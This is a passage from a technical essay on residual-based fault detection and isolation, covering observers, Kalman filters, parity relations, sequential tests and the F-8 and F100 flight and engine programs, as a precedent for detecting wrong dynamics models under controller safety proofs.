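# Residual-Based Fault Detection and Isolation as a Precedent for Detecting Wrong Dynamics Models

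## What a residual is and what it can say about a model

Fault detection and isolation is a branch of control engineering in which engineers run a mathematical model alongside a working machine and treat a difference between the two as evidence that some part of the machine has failed. Nyberg and Frisk (2020), in *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes*, date the first research reports to the start of the 1970s and list chemical plants and aerospace among the earliest applications. The older method, limit checking, sounds an alarm when a signal leaves a preset range. With a model, an engineer can also catch a reading that is well inside its range but wrong for what the machine is doing.

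The comparison matters to anyone who wants to prove that a controller, the algorithm that turns measurements into commands, is safe. A safety proof shows that some quantity, such as a temperature, never leaves a permitted range. It shows this for a dynamics model, a rule that gives the system's next state from its present state and the command. The proof therefore applies to the machine only as long as the model describes it, and the proof can't be used to detect when the model has stopped describing the machine.

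Take a heated vessel. Let x be its temperature above that of the room, and let u be the heating in one time step, both in degrees. The vessel keeps nine tenths of its excess temperature from one step to the next, and a thermometer gives the reading y:

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k), y(k) = x(k)

Suppose the vessel must never be more than 12 degrees above the room. A controller is then some function π from temperature to heating, and it is safe if 0.9x + π(x) is at most 12 for every x from 0 to 12, because a vessel that starts within the limit then stays within it. At the limit, this condition allows heating of at most 1.2. The proof is the same whether an engineer wrote π by hand or reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller by trial and reward, produced it, but it depends on the coefficient 0.9. If the vessel starts to lose heat more slowly, so that the coefficient rises to 0.95, then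 a vessel at 12 degrees with heating of 1.2 goes to 12.6 at the next step, and the proof no longer holds even though the controller hasn't changed.

Learning can make this dependence more serious. Where the reward grows with temperature, training will tend to push π to the limit the proof allows, which leaves no margin for an error in the 0.9. If the engineers trained the controller in a simulation that used the same 0.9, good training results are not independent evidence for the number, so the evidence has to come from the running system. Dynamics invalidation means concluding during operation that the assumed dynamics model no longer describes the system.

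### The model with faults written in

Apart from a term for commands that reach the sensors directly, the standard linear model in Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, looks like this in discrete time:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + B_f f(k) + B_d d(k) + B_w w(k)

y(k) = Cx(k) + D_f f(k) + D_d d(k) + D_w w(k)

The state x, the commands u and the measurements y are now lists of numbers, and the capital letters are fixed matrices. Only u and y are known while the system runs. The signal f is the fault, an unpermitted change in a sensor, actuator or component that makes the system depart from its normal model. The other two unknown signals are present even when the system is healthy. The disturbance d is an outside influence, such as a draft on the vessel, and w is noise, such as flicker in the thermometer. Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge that the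 distinction between d and w is subtle. A disturbance usually has few components and a large effect, so the designer tries to cancel it, while noise has many components and a limited effect.

In this additive fault model, a fault is an extra signal on top of normal behavior. *Failure Accommodation in Linear Systems Through Self-Reorganization* (Beard's 1971 MIT doctoral thesis) put no restriction on how that signal varies with time, so the form covers more faults than it first seems to. A thermometer that reads five degrees low is f = -5 in the measurement equation. A dead heater is f = -u in the state equation, because the fault cancels the controller's command. A change in A fits the form less well, because the signal it adds is proportional to the state.

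### From a model to an observer

The most direct check is to run the model with the same commands as the real vessel and take the difference between the computed temperature, x̂, and the measured one. But if x̂ starts one degree off, the error shrinks by only a tenth per step, so about a third of it remains after ten steps. The effects of small errors in the commands linger in the same way.

An observer is an algorithm that runs the model alongside the system and corrects its state estimate with the measurements. Each step begins with the difference between the reading and the estimate:

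r(k) = y(k) - x̂(k)

The algorithm then moves the model forward one step and adds a fraction of that difference, here 0.4:

x̂(k+1) = 0.9x̂(k) + u(k) + 0.4r(k)

The 0.4 is the observer gain. Subtracting this line from the vessel's own equation gives the estimation error e = x - x̂, and in a healthy vessel e(k+1) = (0.9 - 0.4)e(k) = 0.5e(k). The error halves at every step, and after ten steps a thousandth of it is left. The signal r is the residual: computed from measurements and a model, and near zero while the model holds. (Engineers can also build residuals without an observer, from parity relations, which are equations among measured inputs and outputs alone.)

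Choosing the gain is a compromise, because a large gain corrects the estimate quickly but feeds thermometer noise into it. The Kalman filter, developed in the 1960s, is the observer whose gain is calculated from the noise statistics to minimize the average squared estimation error. For the vessel, 0.4 is the steady Kalman gain when the random variation in the heat balance has 0.44 times the variance of the thermometer noise. The right gain falls toward zero as the thermometer gets noisier and rises toward 0.9 as it becomes nearly perfect. The Kalman filter is aerospace engineers' standard way of combining navigation sensors (Zolghadri, 2017, *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems*), so many vehicles already have a residual available. In Kalman filtering, the residual is called the innovation. When the model and the noise statistics are right,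 successive innovations are uncorrelated and have a variance that the designer can compute beforehand and use to decide what counts as large.

### One residual and several explanations

Suppose the thermometer now develops a constant bias f, so that y = x + f. At the first step the estimate is still correct and the residual equals f. The correction term then pulls the estimate toward the biased readings. The error follows e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) - 0.4f, which settles at -0.8f. The residual, e + f, falls through f, 0.6f, 0.4f and 0.3f toward 0.2f, because the estimate has absorbed four fifths of the bias. With a general gain L the settled residual is 0.1f/(0.1 + L), so an observer that tracks its sensor more closely leaves a smaller residual to reveal the bias.

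Suppose instead that the thermometer works but the insulation is damaged, so that the true coefficient is 0.8. The error then follows e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) - 0.1x(k), and at a steady temperature the residual settles at -0.2x. At room temperature, where x = 0, the residual settles at zero despite the damage, because the vessel has no excess heat to lose. Nyberg and Frisk give an even simpler example of the same problem, a circuit with a battery, a switch and a lamp. If the switch is stuck closed, nobody can detect the fault while the command is "closed" and the lamp is lit.

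At x = 5 the lost insulation gives a settled residual of -1. A thermometer bias of -5 also gives -1. No filter can separate the two cases from settled data, because the data are the same. With heating held at 1, a vessel with the coefficient 0.8 settles at 5 degrees and its thermometer reads 5. A vessel with the coefficient 0.9 settles at 10 degrees, and a thermometer that is five degrees low also reads 5. A steady draft that removes half a degree per step gives the same reading with the same heating. Changing the gain scales all these residuals by the same factor.

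The explanations call for different responses. If an operator wants a reading of 10 and the insulation is at fault, raising the heating to 2 works. If the thermometer is at fault, heating until it reads 10 takes the vessel to 15 degrees, three above the limit. Detection, the decision that something is wrong, would have been correct in both cases. The operator also needs isolation, which means deciding which component or model assumption has failed.

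The residual's history helps somewhat in telling the two faults apart. If both vessels start healthy at 10 degrees, a sudden bias of -5 gives residuals of -5, -3, -2 and -1.5 on the way to -1, whereas the loss of insulation gives residuals that start at zero, reach about -1.5 after three steps and then ease back to -1. This difference depends on the bias being sudden. A thermometer whose bias drifts as -5(1 - 0.8^k) gives the same readings as the uninsulated vessel at every step, so no analysis of u and y could separate the two. If a fault can follow any time course, one sensor is not enough, and isolation also requires an assumption about what faults look like, more sensors, or a change of input. In the example, an operator who assumes a constant bias can distinguish the faults by lowering the heating to 0.5, which shrinks the uninsulated vessel's residual to -0.5 but leaves the biased thermometer's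 at -1. Sheikhi and colleagues call such probing active diagnosis and describe it as promising and underexplored, but good probing inputs are hard to compute.

Beard addressed this ambiguity by using the direction of the error. When the sensors determine the full state, he chose the filter so that errors in every component decay at the same rate. The failure of a particular actuator then pushes the error along one fixed direction in state space, given by that actuator's column of B, however the failure changes over time. The direction identifies the actuator, and the size of the error carries information about the course of the failure. The ambiguity is plain in the vessel example because the vessel has a single state and so a single direction. A Kalman filter suppresses all errors as far as it can, while Beard wanted some errors to stand out, and he remarked that an estimation filter would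 make a good detection filter only "by mere coincidence."

Much of the later theory starts from these detection filters. Harold Jones extended the work to noisy and sampled systems in a second MIT thesis, *Failure detection in linear systems* (1973), and engineers still speak of Beard-Jones filters. Alan Willsky, also at MIT, then brought the scattered methods together in *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1976). The abstract of the version NASA issued in November 1975 covers filters designed to be sensitive to particular failures, statistical tests on innovations, and models in which the system jumps at random between modes. Massoumnia, Verghese and Willsky later recast the identification problem in geometric terms in *Failure Detection and Identification in Linear Time-Invariant Systems*.

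The residual can be exactly zero even when the model is wrong about the state. Beard showed that a change equivalent to choosing new coordinates for the state has no detectable effect on the commands and readings after an initial transient. If the vessel's heater delivers twice the commanded heat and its thermometer shows half the true temperature, the readings still follow y(k+1) = 0.9y(k) + u(k). The residual therefore returns to zero and stays there, although a reading of 10 now means 20 degrees. These two faults are unlikely to occur together, but the example shows that the residual tests only the relation between commands and readings, while a safety proof is usually about the underlying state.

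### Where to put the threshold

A real residual is never exactly zero, so the detector raises an alarm only when the residual's size exceeds a chosen threshold. A false alarm is an alarm while the system is healthy. A missed detection is a fault that raises no alarm within the time allowed, and the detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the alarm. When the residual is noisy, the choice of threshold affects the rates of false alarms and missed detections as well as the detection delay.

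Suppose noise gives the vessel's healthy residual a standard deviation of 0.5, and the residual's values are independent and normally distributed. The table shows the consequences of four thresholds. Its last two columns are for a thermometer bias of -5, after the residual has settled at -1.

| Threshold | False alarms, healthy vessel | Average wait for an alarm | Chance of no alarm in 20 steps |
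|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 22 steps | 2 steps | about 1 in a million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 370 steps | 6 steps | 3% |
| 2.0 | 1 in 15,800 steps | 44 steps | 63% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 1.7 million steps | 740 steps | 97% |

If the bias arrives suddenly, the first residual is around -5 and any of these thresholds detects it immediately. The table applies after that first large residual has passed, or when there isn't one because the fault is incipient, meaning that it starts small and grows slowly. With an incipient fault, the observer absorbs most of the bias as it grows.

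Averaging residuals improves the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. The mean of 16 successive residuals has a standard deviation of 0.125. A threshold of 0.5 on that mean gives one false alarm in about 15,800 averages and almost never misses a settled residual of -1, but detection can take up to 16 steps.

An early simulation study found that real detectors behave differently from such calculations. In *A Dual-Mode Generalized Likelihood Ratio Approach to Self-Reorganizing Digital Flight Control System*, Bueno, Chow and colleagues (1975) used a simplified two-state model of the F-8 aircraft and a Kalman filter. In a linear system, the innovation is the sum of a healthy part and the fault's contribution. That contribution is the fault's size times a pattern the designer can compute in advance, called the failure signature. For the thermometer bias, the signature is the sequence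 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and onward to 0.2. Their detector scored how well recent innovations matched a signature for each possible starting time of the fault within a moving window, and raised an alarm when the score passed a threshold. The theoretical probability of a false alarm was 0.082 at a threshold of 5, 0.030 at 7, 0.0067 at 10 and 0.0009 at 14.

The false alarm rates in simulation were higher than the computed ones. In fault-free runs at a threshold of 5, between 48 and 76 percent of time steps carried an alarm, depending on which of four fault types the detector was built for. Counting repeated alarms about the same supposed fault only once reduced this to between 10 and 15 percent. Bueno and colleagues had only two short runs per detector and expected a larger sample to come closer to theory. They also found that false alarms came in bursts, because one bad data point could set off several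 in succession. Some gap would also be expected because the computed probability applies to a single supposed starting time, while the detector searched many, and noise could trigger a false alarm at any of them. Raising the threshold removed most of the false alarms and hardly affected the detection of large faults, but small faults were detected later or, in some runs, not at all.

### Noise, disturbances and errors in the model

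The calculations so far treat the healthy residual as pure noise. Let a stand for the error in the vessel's coefficient, d for a steady draft and f for a thermometer bias. At a steady temperature the average residual is

r = 2(ax + d) + 0.2f

with noise on top. Everything that the model leaves out or gets wrong arrives through the same channel as the fault. Sheikhi and colleagues write the residual of a general linear filter in the same manner, as a fault contribution plus a "mismatch signature" that collects noise, nonlinearity and unmodeled dynamics. Unmodeled dynamics are real behavior of a healthy system that the model leaves out, for instance the time that the thermometer itself takes to warm up.

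Averaging reduces the noise in a residual but not necessarily the other terms. If the engineers know the coefficient only to within 0.02, a healthy vessel at 12 degrees can show a steady residual of 0.48, and waiting longer doesn't reduce it. The averaged test, which has a threshold of 0.5, then has almost no room for noise. The engineers can raise the threshold to make room, but thermometer errors of up to 2.4 degrees, a fifth of the permitted range, leave a settled residual no larger than model error alone could produce. Distinguishing faults from model error seems to me harder than dealing with noise.

 

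The designer can also build a residual that doesn't respond to disturbances at all. Sheikhi and colleagues include this in their definition of a residual, which must be zero without noise or faults, whatever the disturbance, and must still respond to a fault. That is possible only if the fault affects the equations in a way that the unknown states and disturbances could not reproduce. The vessel doesn't meet this condition, because a draft of unknown and changing size adds a new unknown to the heat balance at every step. A check that is immune to drafts therefore can't use the heat balance, which leaves a single thermometer reading with nothing to compare it to. A second thermometer would make it possible to check the thermometers, but not the insulation.

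Designers rarely know the form of model error well enough to cancel it exactly. Sheikhi and colleagues describe a method that records the mismatch on a healthy system or a detailed simulator, then picks the filter that responds to it least while keeping the response to faults above a minimum. The method depends on representative recordings, and reducing the response to mismatch often reduces the response to faults too. In 1975 Bueno and colleagues listed the effect of model errors on their detector among the key unanswered questions. They planned to test it by designing the detector for one flight condition of the F-8 and simulating the aircraft at another.

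## The F-8 research aircraft: equations in place of a third sensor

A second thermometer on the heated vessel would show that one of the two was wrong as soon as the readings parted, but not which one. The usual remedy is a third thermometer and a majority vote. Engineers call this hardware redundancy: several physical devices do the same job, and a computer compares their outputs or votes on them. Fly-by-wire aircraft, in which a computer stands between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, need a lot of it, because bad readings can make some of them unflyable. But the third sensor of each type does little except vote, as Deckert, Desai and colleagues (1978), in *Reliable Dual-Redundant Sensor Failure Detection and Identification*, pointed out, and once one of the three has failed, the other two are back in the position of the two thermometers. (A vote also assumes that the majority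 is right, which turned out to be false on two Airbus flights.)

The team, from the Draper Laboratory and MIT, proposed using equations in place of a third sensor. This method, called analytical redundancy, checks a measurement against a value computed from other measurements through known equations. The team worked with NASA's F-8, a former Navy carrier jet converted to digital fly-by-wire control. The study began in June 1975 and led to flight tests between 1979 and 1981. *Analytic Redundancy Management Mechanization and Flight Data Analysis* (Deckert, 1983) describes these tests in detail. The engineers were looking for faults in sensors, not changes in the aircraft, but they could only judge a sensor reliably if the equations were accurate.

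### From a disagreement to a verdict

The flight version of the algorithm monitored ten pairs of instruments: three pairs of accelerometers, three of rate gyros, and one each of attitude platforms, altimeters, Mach meters and alpha vanes. Rate gyros measure how fast the aircraft rolls, pitches and yaws, and attitude platforms measure the corresponding angles. An alpha vane is a small weathervane that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft.

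Every 0.06 seconds, the algorithm took the difference between the two readings in each pair and averaged it over the last two to ten samples. Deckert gave each type of sensor a "bias failure magnitude", the size of constant error that the algorithm should be able to isolate. For the pitch rate gyro, this was 0.035 radians per second, or 2 degrees per second. Two sensors counted as disagreeing when their average difference exceeded three quarters of the failure magnitude, which was 1.5 degrees per second for the pitch gyros. This threshold is halfway between an error of half the failure magnitude, which the designers tolerated, and one of the full magnitude.

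A disagreement started the second stage. If gyro 1 read higher than gyro 2, either gyro 1 was reading too high or gyro 2 too low, and the algorithm tested both possibilities against dissimilar instruments. It never declared one gyro failed merely because the other appeared to be working. A sensor with some evidence against it became "conditionally failed", and the algorithm stopped using it in its own calculations while the test continued. Stronger evidence made the failure unconditional. If the disagreement disappeared in the meantime, the algorithm ended the test. If a time limit passed without a decision (eight seconds for a rate gyro), it cleared the alarm and began again.

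This two-stage design protects against model error because the first stage uses no model. A wrong lift coefficient, for example, can't make two alpha vanes disagree. The equations matter only after a disagreement, so they need to be accurate only for the few seconds it takes to isolate the fault. But an error common to both sensors never starts the second stage, so the 1978 design also ran the equations periodically to catch errors such as those caused by heat affecting two sensors mounted side by side. The flight version ran the isolation tests only after a disagreement.

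In a simulation study of the A-7D attack aircraft, Honeywell engineers tried using only one sensor of each type. *Fault Tolerant Digital Flight Control with Analytical Redundancy* (Cunningham, Carlson and Hendrick, 1977) reports that isolating a fault this way was difficult at a reasonable computing load. The engineers too recommended flight tests with pairs of sensors.

### Four families of relations

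The F-8 engineers used four kinds of equation to connect dissimilar instruments.

| Family | What it compares | Knowledge it needs | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational kinematics | Change in attitude angles with summed gyro rates | Geometry of rotation | Misaligned or badly scaled gyros |
| Altitude kinematics | Change in altimeter reading with vertical acceleration summed twice | Gravity, attitude | Altimeter lag and sticking |
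| Translational kinematics | Change in velocity through the air with summed acceleration | Gravity, attitude, rotation, speed of sound | Changing wind |
| Translational dynamics | Measured acceleration with acceleration predicted from the airflow | Aerodynamic coefficients, wing area, mass, control-surface positions | Wrong coefficients or mass |

Kinematic relations describe motion without reference to its causes. With the wings level, the change in pitch angle over one second equals the pitch rate summed over that second, and this stays true if the aircraft stalls or loses part of its tail. The same approach works for changes in speed and height because accelerometers measure the combined effect of lift, drag and thrust, so those forces don't have to be calculated.

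Translational dynamics does require the forces. For sideways acceleration, the relation is roughly

a = (QS/m)(C₁β + C₂δ)

where Q is the dynamic pressure of the oncoming air, S the wing area, m the mass, β the sideslip angle and δ the rudder deflection. The coefficients C₁ and C₂ came from stored functions of Mach number and angle of attack. The mass was uncertain because the flight computers received no fuel reading, so the pilot chose among three stored values, which could leave an error of 5 percent even when he chose correctly. The coefficients could be much further off. When Deckert and colleagues plotted measured sideways acceleration against sideslip for one stretch of flight, C₁ came out at about half the value in NASA's simulator. (A sideslip vane that read twice the true angle would have given the same plot, and the aircraft had only one.)

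The engineers accepted these uncertainties because the dynamic relation reveals faults quickly. It predicts the acceleration at each moment, so a biased accelerometer's reading differs from the prediction from the first sample. A kinematic relation compares changes, so a small error in acceleration takes time to add up to a noticeable error in speed.

Kinematic relations have assumptions too. Translational kinematics uses speed relative to the air, so a steadily strengthening headwind has the same effect on the residual as an accelerometer bias. Because these relations don't include the aerodynamic model, they can't reveal an error in it, but they can help rule out sensor faults. If a set of readings satisfies the kinematic relations but not the dynamic one, an error in the coefficients or the mass becomes more likely. The F-8 algorithm didn't use this inference, because its designers wanted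 to find bad sensors and treated a wrong coefficient as an error to tolerate.

### Cancelling the unknown state

Each of these relations is a parity relation, a check that combines readings into a number that should be zero and needs no observer. The F-8 engineers derived their relations directly from physics. Edward Chow, who had designed the F-8 algorithm's turbulence estimator, later worked with Alan Willsky on a general method for deriving such relations for linear systems, which they presented in *Analytical Redundancy and the Design of Robust Failure Detection Systems* (1984).

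The method starts from the linear model given earlier, with faults, disturbances and noise left out. Successive outputs all depend on the same starting state:

y(k) = Cx(k)

y(k+1) = CAx(k) + CBu(k)

y(k+2) = CA²x(k) + CABu(k) + CBu(k+1)

Stacking s such lines into one gives Y = Ox(k) + TU. Here Y holds the outputs in the window and U the commands, O is the stack of C, CA, CA² and so on, and T collects the effects of the commands. The designer then looks for a matrix P with PO = 0. Multiplying by P removes the state, and what remains is the residual, in the form that Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *System representations in subspaces of finite-sample signals*, use:

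r = P(Y - TU)

With m sensors and n states, the window contains sm readings but only n unknowns. A suitable P therefore exists whenever sm is larger than n, and there are at least sm - n independent relations to choose from.

Suppose a vehicle measures its position p and velocity v every 0.1 seconds. If the velocity hardly changes within a step, the readings p(k), v(k) and p(k+1) depend on the two unknown states through the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.1). The row P = (-1, -0.1, 1) cancels both unknowns:

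p(k+1) - p(k) - 0.1v(k) = 0

If the velocity sensor reads 0.5 m/s too high, the left side becomes -0.05 m. A constant error in position cancels between p(k+1) and p(k), so it affects the left side only at the step when it appears. The F-8 tests for altimeters, Mach meters and attitude angles likewise responded to a change in bias but not to a bias present from the start.

A residual of 0.05 m is hard to detect in noise. If each position reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.42 m. A longer window makes the bias easier to detect. Over 20 steps, the relation compares the total change in position with the sum of 20 velocity readings, so the bias contributes -1 m while the position noise is still 0.42 m. The F-8's kinematic tests summed their residuals from the moment of the disagreement for the same reason.

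The relation is also slightly wrong whenever the vehicle accelerates. At 10 m/s², the vehicle moves 0.05 m farther in each step than the relation predicts, which would exactly hide the bias. Replacing v(k) with the average of v(k) and v(k+1) removes the error when acceleration is constant. The F-8 algorithm averaged present and previous readings in this way to stay accurate during fast maneuvers.

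### Parity relations and observers

For linear systems, parity relations and observers are two ways of computing the same kind of residual. The heated vessel shows how. Its parity relation is

q(k+1) = y(k+1) - 0.9y(k) - u(k)

An observer with a gain of 0.9 produces exactly this residual, because its estimate for the next step, 0.9x̂(k) + u(k) + 0.9(y(k) - x̂(k)), reduces to 0.9y(k) + u(k). The old estimate drops out, and the observer remembers only one reading. With the gain of 0.4 used earlier, the residual follows

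r(k+1) = 0.5r(k) + q(k+1)

so the observer residual is a fading sum of parity residuals. The thermometer bias of -5 gives a steady q of -0.5, and the fading sum builds it up to -1, the value found before.

The same holds in general. Li and colleagues write every observer-based residual as one basic residual passed through a stable filter. A parity relation corresponds to a filter with a finite memory, and any parity residual can always be produced by an observer whose starting error reaches zero after a fixed number of steps. Switching between the two forms therefore can't make an undetectable fault detectable.

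A single wild reading stops affecting a parity residual once it leaves the window, but its effect on an observer fades only gradually. An observer stores only its current estimate, and a Kalman gain weights old readings according to the noise. A parity relation needs no initial estimate and uses only the sensors the designer includes, so it suits a test that starts suddenly and concerns one suspect sensor. In simulations of the A-7D, Cunningham and colleagues found that filters designed by classical methods detected faults about as well as Kalman filters.

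### Wald's two thresholds

The algorithm then had to decide how long to collect residuals before giving a verdict. It used the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The test compares two hypotheses: the residual has mean μ because the sensor has failed, or mean zero because it is healthy. If the noise is normal and independent with standard deviation σ, each new residual r adds

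(μ/σ²)(r - μ/2)

to a running score. This is the logarithm of how much more probable that residual is under failure than under health. (The F-8 reports use the opposite sign.) Let α be the acceptable probability of condemning a healthy sensor and β that of clearing a failed one. Wald's rule is

- declare a failure when the score reaches ln((1 - β)/α)
- declare the sensor healthy when it falls to ln(β/(1 - α))
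- take another reading while it lies between the two

With both error probabilities set to 1 in 10,000, as on the F-8, the thresholds are +9.2 and -9.2. In the vessel example, where the residual settled at -1 and the noise was 0.5, each reading adds 2 to the score on average, so a decision takes about five readings. Averaging a fixed batch of 16 readings gave comparable error rates. No other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer readings on average than this one, whichever hypothesis is true.

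For a few sensors, the time of failure was uncertain, so Deckert reset the score whenever it indicated a healthy sensor and used a slightly higher failure threshold of 11.4. This variant is essentially the CUSUM test.

Wald's guarantee depends on a healthy sensor's residual having a mean of zero. If model error gives a healthy sensor a steady residual b in the direction of μ, the score rises on average when b exceeds μ/2. More readings then strengthen the false conclusion that the sensor has failed, and the 1 in 10,000 error rate no longer holds.

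### Making room for model error

For each test, the 1978 design also calculated how much errors in the equation could change the scores at the current flight condition. Deckert and colleagues listed the possible errors, such as wind, misalignment or wrong coefficients, and the calculation assumed their worst combination. The algorithm accepted the test's result only if the fault, judged by the disagreement between the two sensors, was large enough to outweigh the effect of that combination.

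For the flight version, Deckert built the allowance into the score. With μ positive and E the largest error that the engineers considered plausible, each residual now adds

(μ/σ²)(r - μ/2 - E)

Evidence of failure no longer accumulates against a healthy sensor whose residual stays within E. He also removed the lower threshold, so the test could end only in a declared failure or a timeout. A score above zero made the failure conditional, and a score of 9.2 made it unconditional.

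This protection makes some real faults harder to isolate. A fault of exactly the design size gives r = μ, and the score rises only if E is less than μ/2. If the model error hides part of the fault, E must be less than μ/4. So an engineer can guarantee a verdict on a fault of a given size only if the equation's error is known to be less than a quarter of that size.

The longitudinal accelerometer, for example, had a design failure of 0.2 g. In calm air, the allowance for changing wind was 0.155 g over 12 seconds. While that allowance was growing, a bias raised the score only if it exceeded half the design failure plus the allowance, or 0.255 g. The 0.3 g faults inserted in flight were just above this, and isolating them took about seven seconds. Deckert considered the allowance extremely conservative and suggested lowering it when the turbulence estimate was low. This would have made isolation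 faster, but it would have relied on the turbulence estimator to detect every dangerous wind.

### Simulator, recordings and flight

The engineers tested the method on NASA Langley's F-8 simulator, then on about nine minutes of recorded flight data with faults added, and finally in the air. The table gives the time from the start of a fault to its isolation.

| Faulty sensor | Simulator | Flight recordings | Flight, wings level |
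|---|---|---|---|
| Roll rate gyro | 2.3 s | 2.0 to 4.7 s | 0.5 s |
| Pitch rate gyro | 7.3 s | 1.6 to 34 s | 0.9 s |
| Lateral accelerometer | 1.3 s | 3.6 to 7.6 s | 0.3 s |
| Longitudinal accelerometer | 14.5 s | 80 s, across the speed of sound | 7.3 s |
| Normal (vertical) accelerometer | 6.4 s | 21 to 47 s, one case unresolved | 6.5 s |
| Alpha vane | 2.3 s | 1.3 s | 0.5 s |

The columns don't show steady improvement, because the faults differ in size. In the simulator, the pitch gyro's design failure was 0.006 radians per second. Real gyros had much larger everyday errors, so the engineers raised it to 0.04 for the recordings and then set it at 0.035 for the flights. The faults inserted in flight were 50% larger than that. The algorithm became faster partly because its designers had stopped trying to detect small faults.

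The recordings also contained behavior that the simulator lacked. Near the speed of sound, shock waves disturbed the air sensors, and the readings of healthy Mach meters jumped from 0.95 to 1.02. A bias inserted in one Mach meter at that moment made the healthy meter look like the failed one, and only the allowance for error kept the algorithm from isolating the wrong meter. In a long banked turn, errors in the directional gyros made a healthy pitch gyro look failed for 16 seconds. The allowance again prevented a false isolation, but it delayed the correct one to 34 seconds. A yaw gyro stuck at zero caused eight disagreements within 51 seconds, and the algorithm never isolated it.

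Deckert and colleagues found no false detections or isolations in the simulator or the recordings. The result for the recordings is weak evidence because they had treated nearly all the recorded data as healthy and chosen the failure sizes and allowances so that these data would cause no alarms.

In flight, the algorithm ran alongside the existing sensor monitoring and did not affect the controls. Pilots inserted faults through software and could also introduce model errors. When the lift coefficient was wrong by 10 percent, the algorithm never identified the wrong alpha vane as faulty, but it sometimes failed to determine which one was, mostly at high angles of attack, where the stored functions were least accurate. When a vane's potentiometer actually broke, the algorithm identified that vane as faulty 24 seconds before the existing software detected a disagreement, and the existing software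 could not have determined which of the two vanes was at fault.

The flights also showed that some of the designers' assumptions were wrong. They had expected altitude kinematics to be the best test for the normal accelerometers when the aircraft wasn't banked steeply, and the altimeter's 3.4 m steps to be the main source of error. But the real altimeters lagged by half a second and stuck by an uncertain amount, from 10 to 30 m. With an error allowance large enough to cover this, the test was worse than its alternatives. The attitude gyros weren't accurate enough for the method, and NASA replaced them.

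In the last three flights, the algorithm still had trouble isolating a bias in a normal accelerometer during hard turns. After a long analysis, Deckert traced this to the Mach meters, which drew air through the same pressure openings and both read 0.05 too low. The algorithm was designed to detect a Mach meter failure of that size, but the two meters agreed, so nothing had triggered a test. The relation multiplies airspeed by pitch rate, so the error did little harm in straight flight, but in a turn at 0.09 radians per second it looked like about 0.14 g of acceleration, well over half the failure size for the accelerometer. The isolation worked when Deckert removed the supposed Mach meter bias from the recorded data, which supports his explanation, although nobody had measured that bias independently.

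The flight program lasted about nine hours, which Deckert judged too short to establish rates of false alarms or missed detections. Even nine hours without a false alarm would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of one every three hours. The flights do support his conclusion that deciding whether a slow drift in a residual came from a sensor or from the equation mattered far more than using the optimal statistical test to detect it.

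### After the F-8

Deckert recommended connecting the algorithm to the F-8's controls, at least for a few sensors, but he was more doubtful about using it on ordinary fleets. Making the first version reliable had taken "painstaking and tedious ground analysis" of data from a single aircraft. He considered the method clearly impractical if every aircraft or replacement sensor needed similar work, and suggested that future algorithms estimate sensor errors continuously, as his own already did for the rate gyros.

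Five years later, the method was still at the study stage. In *Analytical Sensor Redundancy Assessment*, a Lockheed-Georgia study funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Mulcare, Downing and Smith (1988) considered an aircraft that needs automatic control to stay stable. They kept ordinary voting until only two sensors of a type remained. If those two disagreed, they used an observer to break the tie, where a conventional system would discard both. Their reliability calculations showed a benefit, but they thought keeping the observer's model accurate as the aircraft changed was perhaps the biggest practical problem, and they did not fully address it. They also doubted that savings on sensors would pay for the additional software and its certification. Computer failures at NASA's simulator prevented the planned real-time tests, and the facility then closed. Mulcare and colleagues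 proposed postponing further work until someone wanted to build a full-scale system.

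## The F100 jet engine: one filter for each possible sensor failure

The F-8 algorithm needed two of every sensor it monitored, because it ran its tests only when the two disagreed. By the time Mulcare and colleagues proposed postponing further work, engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland had begun testing another system on a jet engine. This system had only one sensor for each measurement, so the engineers had to use the model both to detect a failure and to work out which sensor had failed.

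Digital computers were replacing the hydromechanical controls long used in engines. Merrill (1988), in *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines*, counts the sensors among the least reliable parts of a digital engine control. Duplicating them adds cost and weight. NASA's alternative was the Advanced Detection, Isolation and Accommodation program. Accommodation means keeping the engine running after a failure, in this case by replacing the failed sensor's signal with an estimate. The engineers considered a sensor failure critical if it caused a surge (a breakdown of the airflow through the compressor), an overspeeding rotor or a thrust change of 10 percent or more.

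### Five sensors and a simplified engine

The F100, the turbofan engine of the F-15 fighter, has its fan and compressor on separate shafts. The program monitored five sensors, which measured the two shaft speeds, the pressures in the burner and the exhaust nozzle, and the gas temperature at the inlet of the turbine that drives the fan. The controller set the fuel flow, the nozzle area and the angles of two sets of vanes. Other sensors measured the air entering the engine, and the algorithm had to treat their readings as correct.

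No single linear model describes a jet engine from idle to full power and from low to high altitude. The engineers therefore calculated linear models at 109 operating points and fitted smooth functions through their coefficients. DeLaat and Merrill (1990), in *Advanced Detection, Isolation, and Accommodation of Sensor Failures in Turbofan Engines*, give the resulting Kalman filter, which looks like this in the notation used so far:

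dx̂/dt = A(x̂ - x_b) + B(u - u_b) + Kr

ŷ = C(x̂ - x_b) + D(u - u_b) + y_b

r = y - ŷ

The subscript b marks the steady values at the current operating point, and K is the Kalman gain. The model has only four states, but its matrices and steady values change as the engine moves through its operating range. This filter ran continuously and gave the controller estimates of the five measurements.

### Leaving out one sensor at a time

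The algorithm had separate tests for hard failures, which are large and sudden, and soft failures, which are small or grow slowly. The hard test compared each of the five residuals with its own threshold. To set the thresholds, the engineers took the standard deviation of each sensor's noise, enlarged it to cover errors in the model, and doubled the result. For fan speed, the enlarged standard deviation was 300 rpm, so the threshold was 600 rpm.

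Soft failures are harder to isolate because a filter mixes its measurements. If the fan-speed sensor reads slightly high, the correction term shifts all four states, and residuals appear at healthy sensors too. The engineers therefore ran six more Kalman filters. One used all five sensors, and each of the others left out a different one. When the fan-speed sensor fails, only the filter that leaves it out still receives all good data.

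To compare the filters, the algorithm calculated a weighted sum of squared residuals for each:

WSSR_i = Σ_j (r_ij/σ_j)²

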